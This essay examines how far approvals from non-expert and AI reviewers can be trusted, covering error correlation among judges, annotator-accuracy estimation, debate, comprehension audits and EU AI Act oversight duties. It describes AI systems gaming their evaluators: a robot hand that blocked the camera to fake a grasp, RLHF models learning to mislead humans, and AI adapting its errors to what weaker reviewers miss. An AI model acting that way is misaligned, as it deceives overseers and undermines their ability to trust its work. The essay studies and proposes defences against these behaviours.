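People report what they want more reliably than what they know. Li and colleagues suggest letting users switch between longer and shorter answers, so the assistant doesn't have to estimate their expertise. An assistant can't reasonably test every user who claims to be an expert, as EER-Tutor would. It can accept the claim and cut only the background, so that an overconfident user still gets everything essential.

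Both remedies reduce users' privacy. Seven of TalkTuner's 19 users worried about their privacy, and some feared that advertisers would get the information. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them. Those inferences influence the answers even when the dashboard is hidden, but displaying them turns a pattern in a network into labelled data about someone's age or social class, which a company could store or sell. Asking what a user already knows about the task reveals much less. The assistant could also delete the reply when the conversation ends and lose little, because a person's expertise varies so much from one topic to the next.

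## Non-experts who review AI work

An assistant that misjudges a user's knowledge mostly harms that user. A reviewer's mistakes can reach many more people, because reviewers help decide which code a company releases and which answers a model learns to give. Some reviewers now approve work they couldn't reliably do or check unaided. Their approval, like a learner's right answer, may come from knowledge or from a guess.

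### How much an approval is worth

Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and a reviewer judges each answer correctly with probability c. After one approval, the probability that the answer is right is simply c. If a second reviewer with the same c independently approves it too, the probability becomes:

c² / [c² + (1 − c)²]

With c = 0.9, this is 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. With c = 0.6, it is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. An answer with two approvals is therefore almost certainly right when c is 0.9, but wrong nearly a third of the time when c is 0.6. The weaker reviewers would need 11 unanimous approvals to provide as much evidence as two from the stronger ones, because each of their approvals multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5 instead of 9.

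A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake, missing an error and rejecting good work, which correspond to a guess and a slip in knowledge tracing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. An objection therefore multiplied the odds that a rating was wrong by 4.4, but no objection multiplied the odds that it was correct by only 0.90/0.56, or 1.6. If half the ratings had been wrong, a rating that the expert didn't object to would have had a 62% chance of being correct.

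A reviewer's good record of approvals doesn't prove competence. If 95% of an AI's answers are right, a reviewer who approves every answer without reading it will be right 95% of the time.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Two reviewers who both think that longer decimals are larger will both approve the claim that 3.12 is larger than 3.4. The second approval adds almost no evidence, because the same misconception produced both. The table shows how shared misconceptions change the earlier calculation, assuming that the second reviewer sometimes repeats the first one's verdict and otherwise judges independently. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time.

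| Correlation between errors | Right after two approvals, c = 0.9 | Right after two approvals, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.7% | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |

AI judges, models that rate other models' work, share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Given these figures, a second judge's agreement would raise the probability that a verdict is right from 92% to about 95%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

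A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten weaker judges in the same study, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation as those nine could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the judges' errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

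However, greater independence among judges doesn't necessarily make up for weaker judgment. In Hossain and colleagues' study, three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right 91.5% of the time.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

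The calculation needs a value for c, which is easy to measure only if someone already knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate c without those answers. It deals with patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one.

*DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to label videos of people looking bored, confused or engaged. In its description, the program first estimates the most likely label for each video from everyone's labels. It then calculates each annotator's error rates as if those estimates were correct, and uses these rates to improve the estimates. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a stopping point.

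Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model behind this. Each reviewer j has a table of probabilities θⱼ(k, y), the chance of giving verdict y when the truth is k. If a proportion πₖ of all items belong to category k, the probability that a particular item belongs to it is proportional to:

πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the work is right, and each reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong work. If two independent reviewers have accuracies c₁ and c₂ and agree on a proportion a of items, then:

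2a − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1)

Three reviewers give three such equations, enough to solve for their three accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of items, Ana and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For Ana, (2c − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement, with every verdict reversed. The method therefore requires assuming that reviewers are usually better than chance, and Pullin and colleagues' software starts with a weak assumption that they are right 60% of the time. This is reasonable for doctors reading scans, but less so for non-experts judging a subject that many people are misinformed about.

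The method also assumes, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states, that a reviewer's error rate is the same for every item in a category. This is rarely true of review, because some errors are easier to see than others. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest.

The most dangerous assumption is that reviewers err independently. Suppose Ana is still 90% accurate, but Ben and Cal are both 60% accurate and share a misconception, so they agree with each other on 90% of items. Ana agrees with each of them on 58%. Solving the equations then gives estimated accuracies of 95% for Ben and Cal and 59% for Ana. These estimates fit the verdicts perfectly, so a manager would have no warning that the program had wrongly rated the expert lowest.

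*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method can recover both the true labels and the reviewers' abilities, but only if the model is right. With Kohli's nine AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting regained at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *JABER* (2026) proposes treating agreement among judges as a sign either that they are right or that they share a bias. Hossain and colleagues suggest checking judges on a small set of items with trusted answers. For human reviewers, this would mean mixing in some work that an expert has already checked, which would expose Ben and Cal fairly quickly.

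### Separating goals from competence

A reviewer who approves a faulty program may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and wanted to finish early. The tutoring system WEST had the same difficulty with players who ignored good moves, and dealt with it by assuming that each player had one of a few possible goals and trying each goal in turn. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable.

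"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner fits, because the planner could ignore R and always produce that behaviour. The reviewer's approvals are therefore compatible with wanting good programs, bad programs or nothing at all.

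Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. A reviewer who wants correct programs and is fairly good at recognising them would behave the same in every situation as one who wants faulty programs but systematically chooses the opposite of what would achieve that. More observation therefore can't rule out the second description, which is also about as simple as the first. The argument depends on how one measures simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that an artificial measure could favour the first.

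An employer can fairly assume that reviewers are not trying to fail, and can make that assumption safer by paying them for correct verdicts. The employer can less easily ignore whether a reviewer who fails lacks ability or effort, because training helps with the first and a shorter queue of work helps with the second. The *EduPanel* experts often recognised a planted error without changing their own rating, so their final ratings alone would have understated their competence.

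### What the evaluator thought had happened

People who rate an AI's behaviour during training can also have the right goal and still reward the wrong thing. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the AI only placed the hand between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if the hand was holding the ball. The evaluators approved, so the AI was rewarded without grasping anything.

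Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating an evaluator's feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know that an evaluator approved because they thought a robot hand had grasped a ball, the approval is good evidence that grasping is desirable, and training can reward real grasps. This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, much like a tutoring system's model of a student.

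In their theory, an evaluator judges behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether the ball is undamaged. With two features, the evaluator's feedback is:

b₁r₁ + b₂r₂

Here b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, and r₁ and r₂ are the values the evaluator assigns to the features. If every video leaves the evaluator believing that both features are present or that neither is, the feedback determines only the sum r₁ + r₂, so an AI could not tell how bad it would be to grasp the ball and crush it. A video in which the ball is visibly grasped and damaged would separate the two values, just as a well-chosen subtraction problem separates two bugs. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

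The belief model must be able to represent the evaluator's beliefs, but it doesn't have to match them exactly. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model's internal concepts. They haven't tested this with people, and the history of phantom mal-rules is a reason for caution. A wrong belief model would attribute the evaluator's approval to something the evaluator never thought had happened.

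### Giving reviewers help

A more direct remedy is to help non-experts judge better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often the results agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the reviewers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to the reviewers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also giving the reviewers the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of those 280 sentences.

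Reviewers relied too much on the AI when they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. As they gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and some kinds of help that steered them more toward an answer made them less accurate. The best kind of help thus depended on the reviewer's current skill, as it does for learners in the expertise reversal effect.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five experiments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, or in one experiment acted as a single adviser assigned to defend one answer.

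| Help given | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but they probably overstate how much people learned from the debates. The debate group started below 50%, and if people were guessing both times, their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% without any learning. The 57.6% they reached is close to the weaker reviewer's 60% in the approval calculation, so a single verdict after a debate is still poor evidence.

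Reviewers' confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgements. An organisation could accept those judgements and send the rest to experts, though a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

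### Asking experts only about their own field

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one expert's field. The organiser picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer in that expert's field is correct. If the expert says no, the organiser checks whether the AI chose the answer that the expert ruled out. If the AI avoids the ruled-out answer on a proportion q of these questions, its estimated accuracy is:

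(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, because an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, with its errors spread over three wrong answers, will choose a randomly selected wrong answer 10% of the time.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer. At 70% accuracy and four options, the organiser needs about 386 rejections to get an estimate as precise as one from 100 questions with known answers. With ten options, the number rises to about 1,240.

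The formula also magnifies experts' mistakes. If 5% of the answers they rule out are correct, the AI in the example would appear 61% accurate instead of 70%. The method therefore still needs reviewers who are reliable within their own fields. Yin and colleagues report accurate estimates in proof-of-concept tests on medical and financial questions, and used the estimates to improve an AI system. But the estimate is an average over many questions, so a patient can't use it to judge whether a particular diagnosis is right.

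### Testing whether people understand AI-produced research

Experts can become non-expert reviewers of their own projects when an AI does most of the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

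In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced developers described how they supervise software agents. They found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain how it works, why they designed it that way and what the results were, without using AI to answer. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If the team fails, the company must pause any release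 that depends on the work until the team understands it.

Auditors would check only a sample of projects. If a proportion f of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

The evidence so far covers only the problem. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between early 2024 and June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the end. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early level on code with signs of AI use and to 46% on other code. This suggests that reviewers have less attention for each line, although fewer comments could also mean cleaner code. No company has piloted the audits as a remedy, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade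 or whether the audits would reduce errors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and understand what they can and can't do (Article 14), but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

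These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for an overseer, so an organisation could document hours of training without measuring how many errors its overseers catch. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching errors depends on the overseer's competence, but also on whether the errors are detectable and whether the overseer has an effective way to intervene. A radiologist who recognises a bad scan report can't protect the patient if the hospital allows no time to correct it.

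### Whether an AI should estimate its reviewer's competence

An AI could make review considerably more effective by taking each reviewer's weak points into account. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of coding errors and 30% of statistical errors, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the reviewers will catch 60% of them on average when work is assigned at random, but 90% when each piece goes to the reviewer who is stronger in that area. The AI could also explain an unfamiliar statistical test before asking for approval, or call in an expert when neither reviewer is competent to judge.

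The same estimate of a reviewer's knowledge would identify which errors the reviewer is likely to miss. If an AI is rewarded for each approval, a missed error earns as much as correct work, so training could unintentionally teach the AI to make such errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. Models that agree with users' mistakes already have a related fault. Forbidding explicit estimates would not remove the danger, because a chatbot can form an implicit one from the reviewer's messages, as TalkTuner's dashboard showed for traits such as education.

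An estimate of what reviewers know can be useful even if the AI under review doesn't have it. A separate program could test reviewers with planted errors and use the results to assign work, while the AI produces its work without knowing who will check it. The AI does need to know about the reviewer to tailor an explanation to them. It could finish the work before it gets that information and then adapt only the explanation, though a persuasive explanation could still keep the reviewer from noticing an error.

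Organisations could also test for the harm directly. They could choose a reviewer at random for each task, tell the AI who it will be, and have experts check a sample of the work before review. If the work contains more errors when the AI expects a weaker reviewer, the AI is adapting its work to what will pass. This test would miss an AI that had learned to make errors all the reviewers overlook, so the experts need to be more competent than the regular reviewers.
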